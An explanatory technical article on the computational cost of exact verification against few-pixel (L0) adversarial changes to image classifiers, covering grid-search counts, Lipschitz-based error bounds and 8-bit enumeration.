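# The computational cost of exact robustness checks against sparse (L0) input changes

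## What an exact check against a few changed inputs asks

An L0 robustness check determines whether changing a few of a classifier's inputs, such as a few pixels of an image, can change the label it assigns. L0 counts the changed inputs and ignores how large each change is. A check is exact if it always reaches an answer and the answer is always right. Exact checks require a lot of computation. Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2018) argued in *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* that a plain grid search needs on the order of (1 + 1/ε)^n runs of the network in the worst case, where n is the number of inputs and ε is the grid spacing. Whether a check needs that many runs depends on what it must establish.

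### Classifiers and few-pixel attacks

A classifier is a function that takes n numbers, usually scaled from 0 to 1, and returns one score for each possible label. Its answer is the label with the highest score. For MNIST, a collection of 28 by 28 pixel grey images of handwritten digits, n is 784 and there are ten scores, one per digit. The margin is the score of the original label minus the highest score of any other label, so the answer stays the same as long as the margin is above zero. An adversarial example is an altered input that is still close to the original by some measure but that the classifier labels differently.

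Most work on adversarial examples lets the attacker change every pixel slightly. Few-pixel attacks change only a few pixels but can give them any value. In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) changed just one. Their search kept a population of candidate changes, each a position and a colour, and combined them to produce new ones, using only the network's output probabilities. Changing one pixel altered the label of between 22.6% and 35.2% of the images they tried from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, depending on the network. Attacks have improved a great deal since. In the tests of *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network still classified 6.0% of images correctly when the attack could change five of the 1,024 pixels, and 0.1% when it could change ten.

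The attack's failure on the remaining 6% of images doesn't prove that the model is robust on them, since a better search might break those images too. Only a check that covers every permitted change can prove robustness.

The threat extends beyond laboratory images. Ruan and colleagues had in mind a sticker on a street sign, which changes only part of the picture. *Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) gives the example of broken pixels in an LED screen. Dead pixels in a camera sensor produce the same kind of change without an attacker. In text, an attacker can swap a few words of a sentence. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) notes that its results apply to such swaps if each word enters the network as its own block of numbers. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (Morshed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) covers studies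 on medical scans, traffic signs and face recognition, but also criticizes toy benchmarks and narrow datasets.

The changes can be easy to see. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019) points out that altered pixels usually have a completely different colour from their neighbours. The sticker is a somewhat awkward example because it may cover hundreds of adjacent pixels in a photograph, while the main tests of exact checkers allow about five changed pixels.

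### Distance, budget and radius

The L0 distance between two inputs, also known as the Hamming distance, is the number of positions in which they differ. For example, a toy classifier takes three numbers and outputs "bright" if they add up to more than 0.5 and "dark" otherwise. The starting input is (0.9, 0.6, 0.2), which adds up to 1.7. Both (0.9, 0.1, 0.2) and (0.9, 0.59, 0.2) are at L0 distance 1 from it, and (0, 0, 0.2) is at distance 2.

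The budget, t, is the largest number of inputs the attacker may change. At t = 1 the toy classifier is safe, because the most damaging single change sets 0.9 to 0 and still leaves a sum of 0.8. At t = 2 the attacker can set the first two inputs to 0, which leaves a sum of 0.2 and flips the answer to "dark". The maximum safe radius is the largest budget at which no adversarial example exists. Here it is 1, one less than the smallest number of changes that alters the label.

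Papers differ on whether a ball of radius d includes inputs at distance exactly d. In their 2018 preprint, Ruan and colleagues include only inputs at a distance strictly less than d, so a ball of radius 1 contains only the original. Their conference version uses "at most d" instead. This matches their algorithm, which sets the radius to t − 1 when it first finds an adversarial example at t. Su and colleagues print "less than d" with d = 1 for their one-pixel attack, which taken literally forbids any change. From here on, a budget of t allows at most t changes. Zhong and Liu write ε for the budget, as do Deng, He and colleagues (2026) in *FocusBranch*, but here ε always means the grid spacing.

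L0 is not strictly a norm, as Ruan and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. Doubling a vector must double its norm, but the change (0, 0.1, 0) and its double (0, 0.2, 0) each affect one input, so the count stays at 1. L0 is still a valid distance between two inputs. However, the count jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as an input changes, then stays flat, which leaves a gradient-based search no slope to follow. *σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2024) had to replace the count with a smooth approximation so that its attack could minimise it.

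Colour adds another ambiguity, because a colour pixel consists of three numbers and one can count either pixels or numbers. Cinà and colleagues count numbers, which gives a 32 by 32 colour image 3,072 inputs. Zhong and Liu count pixels, and treat a pixel as changed if any of its three numbers changes, which gives 1,024. Safety against five changed pixels implies safety against five changed numbers, but the reverse does not hold, because five changed pixels can mean fifteen changed numbers. The amount of work also differs. There are about 9.3 × 10^12 ways to choose five pixels out of 1,024 and about 2.3 × 10^15 ways to choose five numbers out of 3,072, but each choice of pixels leaves fifteen values to examine instead of five. For grey images the two counts are the same.

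### The shape of the region to check

Once the attacker has picked which t inputs to change, each of them can take any value from 0 to 1, while the others keep their original values. The permitted inputs then form a t-dimensional box, which is a line segment for one changed input, a square for two and a cube for three. There are C(n,t) ways to pick t inputs out of n, each giving one box, and the region within the budget is the union of these boxes. The boxes also contain every input with fewer than t changes, because a picked input may keep its original value.

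In the toy example with t = 1, the region consists of three line segments that run parallel to the axes and cross at (0.9, 0.6, 0.2). With t = 2 it consists of three squares that meet at the same point.

This region is not convex, meaning a straight line between two of its points can leave it. With t = 1, both (0, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.9, 0, 0.2) lie within the budget, but their midpoint, (0.45, 0.3, 0.2), differs from the original in two positions and lies outside. Fast verifiers generally work on convex regions. When every pixel may change by a small amount, the region is a small box, which these verifiers can check in one pass. The smallest box around an L0 region is the entire input space, as Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen observe. No useful classifier gives every possible image the same label, so a checker has to split the region up or enclose it in a tighter convex shape.

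### Which inputs, and which values

The work has two parts. One is choosing which inputs to change. For a 784-pixel image there are 784 boxes at a budget of one, and *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) gives 2.4 × 10^12 for a budget of five. The boxes that contain adversarial examples can be rare. *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) identified 47 pixels at which a one-pixel attack worked on an image of a 7, but only one on an image of a 2, so a search that skipped that pixel would have missed the attack.

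The other part is to search the values inside each box. In the toy example at t = 2, only the square for the first two inputs contains adversarial examples. They fill a corner triangle where the two values add up to at most 0.3, which is 4.5% of the square. Trying the four corners would be enough here because the toy classifier only adds its inputs. It isn't enough for a neural network, whose margin can be negative at some mid-grey value and positive at both black and white. Ruan and colleagues therefore treat each box as a separate optimisation problem, in which they find how far the original label's score can fall. For twenty MNIST images at a budget of one, there are 15,680 such problems, each with one unknown. At a budget of five, each problem has five unknowns.

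Attack designers split the task in the same way. Zhong and Liu write a change as a mask that marks the altered pixels, multiplied by a set of magnitudes, and update the mask and magnitudes separately. But an attacker can stop at the first combination of pixels and values that works, while a checker has to rule out every combination before it can answer "safe".

### Two questions and their answers

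A user can ask whether any adversarial example exists at a given budget t, or ask for the maximum safe radius itself. Deng and colleagues built their verifier for the first question, and it returns either "verified" or an adversarial example. Ruan and colleagues set out to compute the maximum safe radius.

Asking the first question at increasing budgets answers the second. A larger budget only enlarges the region, so an input that is safe at t is safe at every smaller budget, and one can ask about t = 1, 2, 3 and so on until the answer is "unsafe". The later questions involve far more boxes than the early ones. For an image whose classification takes thirty changes to flip, the exact radius may be infeasible to compute even though the question at t = 3 is manageable. Someone who only needs assurance against three faulty pixels has no reason to compute the radius.

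When the exact radius is too hard to compute, it can still be bounded. A lower bound of 2 means that changing one or two inputs provably cannot alter the label. Attacks supply only upper bounds. An adversarial example with six changes, for instance, shows that the radius is at most 5. (Ruan and colleagues would give the upper bound here as 6, the number of changes that suffices for an attack.) Together, these two bounds show that budgets up to 2 are safe and budgets of 6 or more are unsafe, but they leave 3, 4 and 5 undecided.

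A verifier is sound if it never calls an unsafe input safe, and complete if, given enough time, it always reaches an answer. A verifier with both properties is exact, provided it has to give an adversarial example whenever it answers "unsafe". Without that condition, a program that always printed "unsafe" would qualify. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) includes the condition in its definition of soundness, which requires a verifier to produce only genuine counterexamples and valid proofs. Usage varies, though. A survey, *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), ties completeness to the absence of false alarms, and *Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks* (2022) notes that the literature often uses "complete" to mean both sound and complete.

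A false "safe" is the most dangerous failure, because the user deploys the classifier believing that no change within the budget can fool it, and nothing in the verdict reveals the mistake. A false "unsafe" may lead someone to reject or retrain a good network, but it is easy to catch by counting the changed inputs in the supposed adversarial example and running the network on it once. An "unknown" is not an error, but it leaves the question unanswered. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) describes incomplete verifiers as certifying a fraction of the robust inputs and leaving the rest undetermined.

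*SoundnessBench* (2024) warns that bugs can make a verifier unsound even when its theory is correct, and that outsiders can hardly test a "safe" verdict when no other verifier can refute it. It therefore provides test problems with counterexamples planted in advance, using networks trained to hide them from attacks. A verifier that answers "safe" on any of these problems is wrong. Deng and colleagues prove their verifier sound and complete, but only on the assumption that the optimisation solver it calls for the hardest cases is sound and complete too.

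## How the worst-case count for grid search is derived

An input can take infinitely many values between 0 and 1, so no program can try them all. Grid search instead tries a fixed number of samples per input and runs the network on every combination. If it never finds an adversarial example, this takes (1 + 1/ε)^n runs.

### Searching a region point by point

Attempts to check a network over a whole region predate this count. *Method of verifying pretrained neural net mapping for use in safety-critical software*, a patent for flight software, describes how to check a trained network that replaces a look-up table. The procedure first sets a lower and an upper limit for each input, which together enclose everything the network can receive.

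Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016), in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, searched such regions for image classifiers. They justified using separate points by noting that digital images are discrete, since each colour value is one of 256 levels. A search in steps of one level would miss nothing, but they called it "exhaustive, albeit impractical".

The smallest demonstration of the tool used a network with two inputs, trained to tell whether a point lies above or below a curve. Letting each input stay the same, fall by 1 or rise by 1 from the starting point (3.59, 1.11) gives 3 × 3 = 9 points. All nine had the same label, although the region around them also contained points with the other label. The tool found the change of label only after it moved to the network's first hidden layer and took finer steps there. Nine runs take almost no computation, but the same three choices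 for each of 784 inputs would give 3^784 points, or about 10^374.

Huang and colleagues reduced the number of combinations by splitting the inputs into groups and searching one group at a time. For example, twenty inputs with two options each have 2^20 = 1,048,576 combinations, while four groups of five have 4 × 2^5 = 128. Searching the groups separately assumes that they are independent. An exact L0 check can't rely on this assumption, because an attack may need to change one pixel in each of two groups.

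### Adding up the subsets

In Theorem 5, in an appendix, Ruan and colleagues state that a deterministic algorithm can compute the maximum safe radius in O((1 + 1/ε)^n) time in the worst case, where O(...) means "at most a constant multiple of". They also claim in the theorem that the problem is NP-hard, which needs a separate argument. To prove the time bound, they count the network evaluations in a plain grid search.

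The search begins by changing d = 1 input and then raises d by one at a time. At each level it goes through all C(n,d) ways to choose d inputs. It tries Δ = 1/ε samples for each chosen input, which makes Δ^d combinations, and keeps the other inputs at their original values. Level d therefore takes C(n,d) × Δ^d evaluations. If the search finds no adversarial example on the way, it continues to d = n, and the total is

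C(n,1)Δ + C(n,2)Δ² + … + C(n,n)Δ^n.

By the binomial theorem, this sum equals (1 + Δ)^n − 1. To expand (1 + Δ)^n, one picks either 1 or Δ from each of the n brackets, multiplies the picks, and adds the products for every possible set of picks. There are C(n,d) ways to pick Δ exactly d times, and each contributes Δ^d. These are the same terms as in the search, except that the expansion also includes d = 0, whose term equals 1 and must be subtracted.

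With three inputs and ε = 0.25, there are four samples per input:

| Changed inputs (d) | Ways to choose them | Combinations of samples | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 2 | 3 | 16 | 48 |
| 3 | 1 | 64 | 64 |
| Total | | | 124 |

The total is 5^3 − 1. Ruan and colleagues leave out the −1 and give the sum as (1 + 1/ε)^n. Their co-author Wu (2020) repeats the equation in *Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*. The slip is harmless because the extra 1 counts the evaluation of the original input, which is needed anyway to find the original label, and a difference of 1 does not change the bound in O notation.

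Ruan and colleagues used ε = 0.25 in their tests on 784-pixel MNIST images, which gives 5^784 combinations per image, or about 10^548. A computer that had run the network 10^18 times a second since the Big Bang would have completed fewer than 10^36 runs. A coarser grid doesn't help much, because n is in the exponent. Even with only one sample per input besides the original value, there are 2^784 combinations, or about 10^236.

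Almost all of these evaluations change most of the image. In a random evaluation from the full search, each pixel has a four in five chance of differing from its original value, so typically about 627 pixels change. More than 99% of the evaluations change between 590 and 665 pixels. Few people would expect a classifier to assign the same label after changes of that size.

Enumeration is practical when there are few inputs. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) describes a method that rounds each input to a fixed set of values before it reaches the network, then tries every combination. The result is exact for the rounded system, since the network never receives any other values. The paper recommends the method only for networks with low-dimensional inputs and few enough combinations.

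### When the search runs to the end

The search can need fewer evaluations than the worst case, as it does for the toy classifier from the previous section, which outputs "bright" when its inputs add up to more than 0.5. If the search starts from (0.9, 0.6, 0.2) again and the four samples are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, none of the 12 evaluations at d = 1 changes the label. Exactly one of the 48 at d = 2 changes it to "dark", because (0.125, 0.125, 0.2) adds up to 0.45. The search therefore stops somewhere between its 13th and 60th evaluation, depending on the order in which it tries the points, and skips the 64 evaluations at d = 3.

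To get the full count, Ruan and colleagues assume that the maximum safe radius is n. If a ball of radius n includes images at distance n, this means that the network gives every possible image the same label. Their preprint excludes those images from the ball, which allows one other case: a network whose only adversarial examples differ from the original in every pixel. The search must then still enter the last level, and in the worst case it finds an adversarial example only at the final point.

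A useful classifier is far from this case. If a network correctly labels one image as a 7 and another as a 1, changing the pixels in which they differ turns one label into the other, so the maximum safe radius of either image must be smaller than the number of those pixels. Two MNIST images usually share hundreds of black background pixels, so the radius is far below 784.

Measured radii are much smaller still. Ruan and colleagues tested 5,300 digit images shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels and estimated the average maximum safe radius at about 2.1, compared with a worst case of 196 for images of that size. They singled out one image as hard for their method because the first round of the search showed only that 27 changes were enough to alter its label. Wu reports that the smallest sufficient number was three.

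Despite these results, the worst-case formula is still a valid upper limit for every network, including one that ignores its input. But it is a poor estimate of how long a search will take on an ordinary image, which depends mainly on how soon the search finds an adversarial example.

### What counts as an evaluation

The formula counts each sample as one evaluation. Ruan and colleagues, however, write that their software needs only "a single DNN query" (DNN means deep neural network) to examine all the samples at a given budget. They count one query because the software sends the samples to a graphics processor in one large batch. Wu uses "network query" in both senses, for a whole batch when describing the algorithm and for a single sample in the theorem.

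Batching saves time but doesn't reduce the number of samples. In Ruan and colleagues' tests, parallel processing made the computation 38 times faster on an MNIST network and 93 times faster on a CIFAR-10 network. Dividing 10^548 by 38 still leaves more than 10^546. The formula also doesn't include the time per evaluation, which depends on the size of the network.

### A search that ignores how the network works

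Grid search uses only the network's inputs and output scores, so its worst-case count is the same for a network with a million parameters as for the toy classifier, given the same n and ε. A limit on how fast the scores can change affects how accurate a given grid is, but it doesn't appear in the count.

Someone who knows that the toy classifier adds its inputs can find the radius much faster. The best attack sets the largest inputs to 0 first, so two evaluations, one with the largest input at 0 and one with the two largest at 0, are enough to find the radius of 1. For a similar classifier with 784 inputs, this procedure would take at most 784 evaluations, while the worst-case formula still gives 10^548 at ε = 0.25.

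The number of points a grid needs generally grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. An appendix to *Feedback Descent* (2025), a paper on improving text through comparisons, analyses the search for the maximum of a smooth, single-peaked function using only the function's values. Suppose the search region is a ball of radius R in n dimensions, and every location in it is within a distance r of a grid point. Balls of radius r around the grid points then cover the region. Since the volume of a ball is proportional to the nth power of its radius, the grid needs at least (R/r)^n points, and halving r multiplies this minimum by 2^n. The exponential cost in this example comes from using a grid, since a function with a single smooth peak is one of the easiest to maximise with a method that can measure its slope.

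### The sum as one grid

A simpler way to get the total (1 + Δ)^n is to count the values each input can take. There are 1 + Δ of them, the original value and the Δ samples, so n inputs have (1 + Δ)^n combinations, including the original input. Going through the subsets level by level visits this grid of combinations in order of how many inputs have changed. In the toy example, the grid has 5^3 = 125 points: the original, 12 with one change, 48 with two and 64 with three.

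In a 32 by 32 colour image, each of the 3,072 numbers can keep its original value or take one of four samples, so the grid has 5^3072 points, or about 10^2147. If the search instead chooses whole pixels and tries every combination of samples for the three numbers in each, a pixel has either its original colour or one of 4^3 = 64 others, and the total is 65^1024, or about 10^1856. This total is smaller because the search skips colours that combine original and sampled numbers within one pixel.

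The explanation assumes that an input's original value is never one of its samples. Otherwise the search repeats points. If the toy search started from (0.875, 0.625, 0.125), all three original values would be among the four samples. The 12 evaluations at d = 1 would include the original input three times and only 9 new points. The 48 evaluations at d = 2 would include 27 new points, and the 64 at d = 3 would include another 27. The 124 evaluations would cover only 64 different points, all of which would be covered by the evaluations at d = 3 alone.

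Wu's thesis gives an example that avoids the repetition. If a pixel is originally 0 and ε = 0.1, the samples are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. These are ten new values, or eleven with the original.

If the samples include some original values, a program can save work by skipping points it has already tried. When m of the n original values are among the samples, the number of different points is Δ^m × (1 + Δ)^(n−m). For an MNIST image with 600 black pixels, a set of four samples that includes 0 but none of the other pixels' values gives about 10^490 points instead of 10^548, which is still far too many to search.

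### The comparison with L1 and L2

In Remark 1, Ruan and colleagues conclude that the maximum safe radius is harder to compute for L0 than for L1 (the sum of the sizes of all changes) or L2 (straight-line distance). Their reason is that grid search needs (1 + 1/ε)^n evaluations for L0 but only (1/ε)^n for the other two. Wu's thesis repeats the remark.

The worst-case count is higher for L0 than for L1 and L2 only because the L0 grid includes one extra value per input, the original value. L0 distance counts the inputs that change, so if the grid left out the original values, every point on it would differ from the original in all n inputs, and the search could never find an adversarial example with few changes. L1 and L2 grids can omit the original values because a nearby sample adds only a little to the distance.

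The extra value makes the L0 count (1 + ε)^n times as large as the other count. For 784 inputs, this factor is about 10^76 at ε = 0.25, about 2,400 at ε = 0.01, and 2.2 at ε = 0.001. A real difference in difficulty between the problems should not almost vanish as the grid becomes finer.

Grids for L1 and L2 often contain the extra value too. Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018), several of whom also co-wrote the L0 paper, developed a grid method for L1, L2 and L∞ (the size of the largest single change) in *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*. Their grid points lie at whole steps from the original input, so the original value is always on the grid. With a step of 0.25, a pixel at 0.9 can take four values (0.15, 0.4, 0.65 and 0.9), while a black pixel can take five (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1), or 1 + 1/ε. Most pixels in an MNIST image are black,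 so over the full range of values this grid is much closer in size to the supposed L0 grid than to (1/ε)^n.

Wu and colleagues note that their results do not extend to L0, but an L0 search can still place its samples in the same way. In the toy example, each input then has its original value and three others, so the full search takes 4^3 − 1 = 63 evaluations instead of 124, but coverage is slightly worse near the ends of the range. For example, the value 0 is now 0.15 from the first input's nearest sample, up from 0.125.

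A program could use one search to find the smallest L0, L1 and L2 distances to an adversarial example on a grid that includes the original values. It would record the label at every grid point, then compute all three distances for each adversarial example it found and pick the smallest of each kind, without evaluating the network again.

Each of the two counts is only an upper limit on the work its problem requires, because it measures one procedure that works, and a better procedure might need less. Even a large gap between the counts therefore wouldn't show that L0 is the harder problem. To show that, Ruan and colleagues would have to prove that every method for L0 needs more work than some method for L1 or L2, and Remark 1 contains no such proof.

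## What the error tolerance controls

The error tolerance ε is the grid spacing. It sets the base of the worst-case count (1 + 1/ε)^n but not the exponent. Halving ε from 0.25 to 0.125 raises the base from 5 to 9, which multiplies the count by 1.8^n, or about 10^200 for a 784-pixel MNIST image. Enlarging the image to about 1,070 pixels while keeping ε at 0.25 would raise the count by the same factor.

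For a fixed set of t inputs, halving ε multiplies the amount of computation by only 2^t. The count rises from 16 to 64 with two pixels, and from 1,024 to 32,768 with five.

A finer grid leaves smaller gaps in which an adversarial example could be missed. Whether a gap of a given size can contain one depends on how fast the network's scores can change within it.

### From grid points to every value

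A function g has Lipschitz constant K if moving its input by a distance d never changes its output by more than K × d. In symbols,

|g(x) − g(y)| ≤ K · ‖x − y‖ for all x and y,

where ‖x − y‖ is the Euclidean (straight-line) distance. If K = 10, changing one pixel from 0 to 0.1 changes the output by at most 1. Any number larger than K also satisfies the condition, so a check can use an upper bound when nobody knows the smallest valid K.

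In their Theorem 2, Ruan and colleagues use this limit to show how far the lowest value on a grid can be from the true minimum. They state the theorem for the network's whole list of scores, but a list has no minimum, so g has to be a single number. The natural choice for a robustness check is the margin. Suppose that t chosen inputs may vary and that every value from 0 to 1 lies within ε/2 of a sample. Then

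lowest margin on the grid − lowest margin in the box ≤ K · (ε/2) · √t.

To prove this, let x* be the point in the box with the lowest margin. For each of the t inputs, some sample lies within ε/2 of that input's value at x*. These samples form a grid point x, which differs from x* by at most ε/2 in each of the t inputs and not at all in the others. By Pythagoras's theorem, the two points are at most √(t · (ε/2)²) = (ε/2)√t apart. The margin at x is therefore at most K · (ε/2) · √t higher than the margin at x*, and the lowest margin on the grid is no higher than the margin at x.

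The toy classifier reaches this limit. Its margin is the sum of its inputs minus 0.5. The check again starts from (0.9, 0.6, 0.2) and varies the first two inputs, with four samples per input from 0.125 to 0.875. The lowest sum is 0.45 on the grid and 0.2 in the box, a difference of 0.25. The sum changes fastest when both inputs change by the same amount, at a rate of √2 per unit of distance, so K = √2 and the limit is √2 × 0.125 × √2 = 0.25.

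In this example K covers only the two inputs that vary. For a classifier that adds up 784 inputs, K is 28 if all of them can vary and √2 if only two can. Ruan and colleagues state their bound for all n inputs, with √n in place of √t. For two changed pixels in an MNIST image, that factor is 28 instead of 1.41, so the bound is about twenty times looser than necessary.

The reader can also choose the distance measure, but L0 distance would not work here. However fine the grid is, the nearest grid point usually differs from x* in all t inputs, so the L0 version of the bound is K · t at every ε.

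The position of the samples matters too. Wu's samples are at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, so the value 0 is 0.1 from the nearest sample, twice the distance that the theorem assumes. This doesn't matter for a pixel that was originally black, because the search has already covered its original value.

### How fine the grid must be

Let γ be the lowest margin on the grid. The lowest margin in the box is then at least γ − K · (ε/2) · √t, so no change to these t inputs can alter the label if

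ε < 2γ / (K√t).

For example, if K = 10, γ = 0.2 and t = 2, the spacing must be below 0.4/14.14, or about 0.028, which requires at least 36 samples per pixel. Each pair of pixels then needs 36² = 1,296 evaluations, compared with 4² = 16 for the 4 samples per pixel that Ruan and colleagues used.

With 4 samples, the bound can't prove this network safe even against a single changed pixel. At ε = 0.25 and t = 1, the margin at a point between two samples could be 10 × 0.125 = 1.25 lower than at the nearest sample. Ruan and colleagues work with confidences, which run from 0 to 1, so the margin at a grid point would be only 1 even if the network were fully confident in the original label. To certify a margin of 0.2 at this spacing, K would have to be below 1.6.

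A low K does not help if the margins are proportionally low. Dividing all of a network's raw scores by ten divides both K and γ by ten but leaves the labels and the required spacing unchanged.

The number of samples required per pixel also rises with the budget, because of the factor √t. With the same K and γ, five changed pixels need 56 samples each, or about 5.5 × 10^8 evaluations for a single set of five. If all 784 pixels may change, each needs about 700 samples, and the full search takes more than 10^2231 evaluations. The 10^548 evaluations for ε = 0.25 would therefore complete the search but not prove the image safe, which would take far more by this method.

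### What a grid result proves

Only "safe" verdicts depend on ε. A misclassified grid point is an adversarial example whatever the value of ε, but if every grid point has the original label, this proves nothing about the values in between unless the grid is fine enough for the network's K.

A coarse grid can miss values that change the label. Suppose a network's margin depends on one pixel and is 0.2 for nearly all of its values. Between 0.22 and 0.28, the margin falls in a straight line to −0.1 at the midpoint and then rises again. The slope is 10, so K = 10. Three hidden units can produce this dip if they use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Values between 0.24 and 0.26 change the label, but the margin is 0.2 at all four samples of the ε = 0.25 grid.

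The spacing rule prevents a false "safe" here. At ε = 0.25 the margin must exceed 1.25, so the verdict is "unknown". With 36 samples, the two nearest to the dip's midpoint are at 0.236 and 0.264, where the margin is about 0.04. This is positive but below the 0.14 that the rule requires at this spacing. Certifying a margin of 0.04 would take 129 samples, and one of them falls at 0.252, inside the adversarial range.

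Ruan and colleagues call ε "the error tolerance for each dimension", but it does not limit the error in the computed radius. A search that tests the label at every grid point can overestimate the radius by any amount, though it can never underestimate it. If the network above has 784 inputs and the image's one relevant pixel is black, changing that pixel to 0.25 alters the label, so the maximum safe radius is 0. A search at ε = 0.25 would find no adversarial example at any level and would return 784. More realistically, the grid might contain another attack that needs thirty changes, and the search would then return 29.

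This affects the lower bounds that Ruan and colleagues compute. They state in Theorem 3 that a lower bound of 2, for example, guarantees safety against every change of up to two pixels. But neither ε nor K appears in their proof, where they treat the lowest confidence on the grid as the lowest in the box. Their listed settings for the MNIST tests include ε = 0.25 but no Lipschitz constant, without which the guarantee covers only the grid points.

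Their procedure can also miss label changes in a way that a finer grid would not fix. For each image, it finds the grid point where confidence in the original label falls the most, and checks the label only there. With more than two labels, the label can stay the same at that point but change at another. For example, the confidences might be 0.35 for the original label and 0.33 and 0.32 for two others at the point it checks, but 0.45 for the original label and 0.55 for one of the others at a point it skips. Searching instead for the lowest margin, which is the original label's confidence minus the highest confidence among the other labels, solves the problem and needs no extra evaluations.

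### Pixels with 256 values

If the attacker can only submit 8-bit images, trying all 256 levels of each changed pixel gives an exact result without needing a Lipschitz constant.

Checking every possible change to one pixel of an MNIST image takes 784 × 256, or about 200,000, evaluations of the network. For two pixels, there are 306,936 pairs with 65,536 combinations of values each, or about 2.0 × 10^10 evaluations. A computer that ran the network a million times a second would finish the two-pixel check in under six hours, but the three-pixel check would take it more than forty years.

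Colour greatly increases the number of evaluations. A pixel stored as three 8-bit numbers has 256³, or about 16.8 million, possible colours. Checking every single-pixel change to a 32 by 32 colour image therefore takes about 1.7 × 10^10 evaluations, almost as many as checking every two-pixel change to an MNIST image.

The result is exact only for the images that the program enumerates. Some systems resize or average an image before it reaches the network, which can produce values between the 256 levels. For these systems, the program has to change the stored image and run the whole system on it, including the resizing or averaging. A "safe" verdict doesn't cover an attacker who can feed the network arbitrary decimal numbers. Conversely, a check that treats pixels as continuous may find an adversarial example with a pixel value of 0.253, which lies between levels 64 and 65, so no 8-bit image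 contains it.

For 8-bit images, enumeration also limits how fine a grid is worth using. With γ = 0.2 and t = 2, the spacing rule requires more than 256 samples per pixel once K exceeds about 72. Above that value, trying all 256 levels takes less computation and is more reliable.

### How well the Lipschitz constant can be bounded

The simplest upper bound on K is the product of the spectral norms of the layers' matrices. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix and then applies an activation function to each result. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector, and ReLU never increases distances. The survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) explains that the product therefore bounds K for the whole network.

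The product is quick to compute but can be much larger than K, because the next layer may shrink the direction that one layer stretches most. Suppose one layer doubles its first input and halves its second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they return every positive input unchanged, so K is 1 for such inputs, but the product is 2 × 2 = 4. For thirty such layers, the product is 2^30, or about a billion.

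Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, tested a 30-layer network with five inputs, for which the product bound was 3.07 × 10^10. At the centre of the region they studied, the network's actual rate of change was 0.0015. The network may be steeper elsewhere in the region, so the bound may be less loose than this difference suggests.

Training strongly affects the product. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports values of about 1 to 1.5 for MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks trained to keep K low, and about 325 to 632 for CIFAR-10 networks trained without this constraint. Xu and Sivaranjani report 236.4 for a small MNIST network whose training penalised steep slopes.

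These bounds apply to the raw scores, while the examples above use confidences. Softmax, which turns scores into confidences, has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2, according to Luo and colleagues, who correct earlier work that gave it as 1. They also show that the margin can change up to √2 times as fast as the list of scores it comes from, since one score can fall while another rises. A raw-score bound of L therefore gives K = L/√2 for the margin between confidences. The table applies the spacing rule to each network, with γ = 0.2 and two changed inputs.

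| Network | Bound on raw scores | Samples per input | Evaluations per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST or CIFAR-10, trained for low K (Chiu and colleagues) | 1.5 | 4 | 16 |
| MNIST, steep slopes penalised (Xu and Sivaranjani) | 236.4 | 592 | 350,000 |
| CIFAR-10, no constraint, lowest (Chiu and colleagues) | 325 | 813 | 660,000 |
| CIFAR-10, no constraint, highest (Chiu and colleagues) | 632 | 1,581 | 2.5 million |
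| Any network, all 8-bit values | not needed | 256 | 65,536 |

Only networks trained for low K can use a coarse grid, and that training also limits how large their margins can become. For other networks, enumerating the 8-bit values takes fewer evaluations than using a grid. If the bound on K is ten times too high, each input needs ten times as many samples, and a set of t inputs needs 10^t times as many evaluations.

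LipSDP (2019) obtains tighter bounds by treating all the layers together in one semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem over matrices. In *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026) describe LipSDP as tight but needing increasingly more computation for deeper networks. A later method, ECLipsE, solves a series of smaller problems and is nearly as tight, while its faster variant is looser. Chiu and colleagues consider semidefinite methods for verification impractical above about 10,000 neurons, and the larger MNIST network that Ruan and colleagues tested had tens of thousands.

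Limiting the bound to a small region can also tighten it. Xu and Sivaranjani compute bounds that hold within a given distance of one input. For their 30-layer network, these bounds fell by many orders of magnitude as the region shrank, and came close to the rate of change at the input itself. For the MNIST network, they proved robustness over distances that were on average 6.14 times as large as with the product bound.

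The gain is harder to use against few-pixel attacks, because a changed pixel can take any value in its range, which can put the input outside the small region. A checker could instead compute a separate bound around every grid point, valid up to a distance of (ε/2)√t. The grid points could then be farther apart where the network's output is nearly flat, but each local bound takes more computation than one evaluation. The method can also restrict the bound to chosen inputs, which suits an L0 check because only t inputs vary.

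The bound on K must be proven. CLEVER, another method in the survey by Luo and colleagues, estimates K from the slopes at sampled points. It works on large networks, but its estimate can be too low. In the earlier example with the dip, the margin is flat over 94% of the pixel's range. Ten random samples would all land on the flat part 54% of the time, giving an estimate of 0 for K. Any grid would then seem fine enough, and the network would wrongly pass the check.

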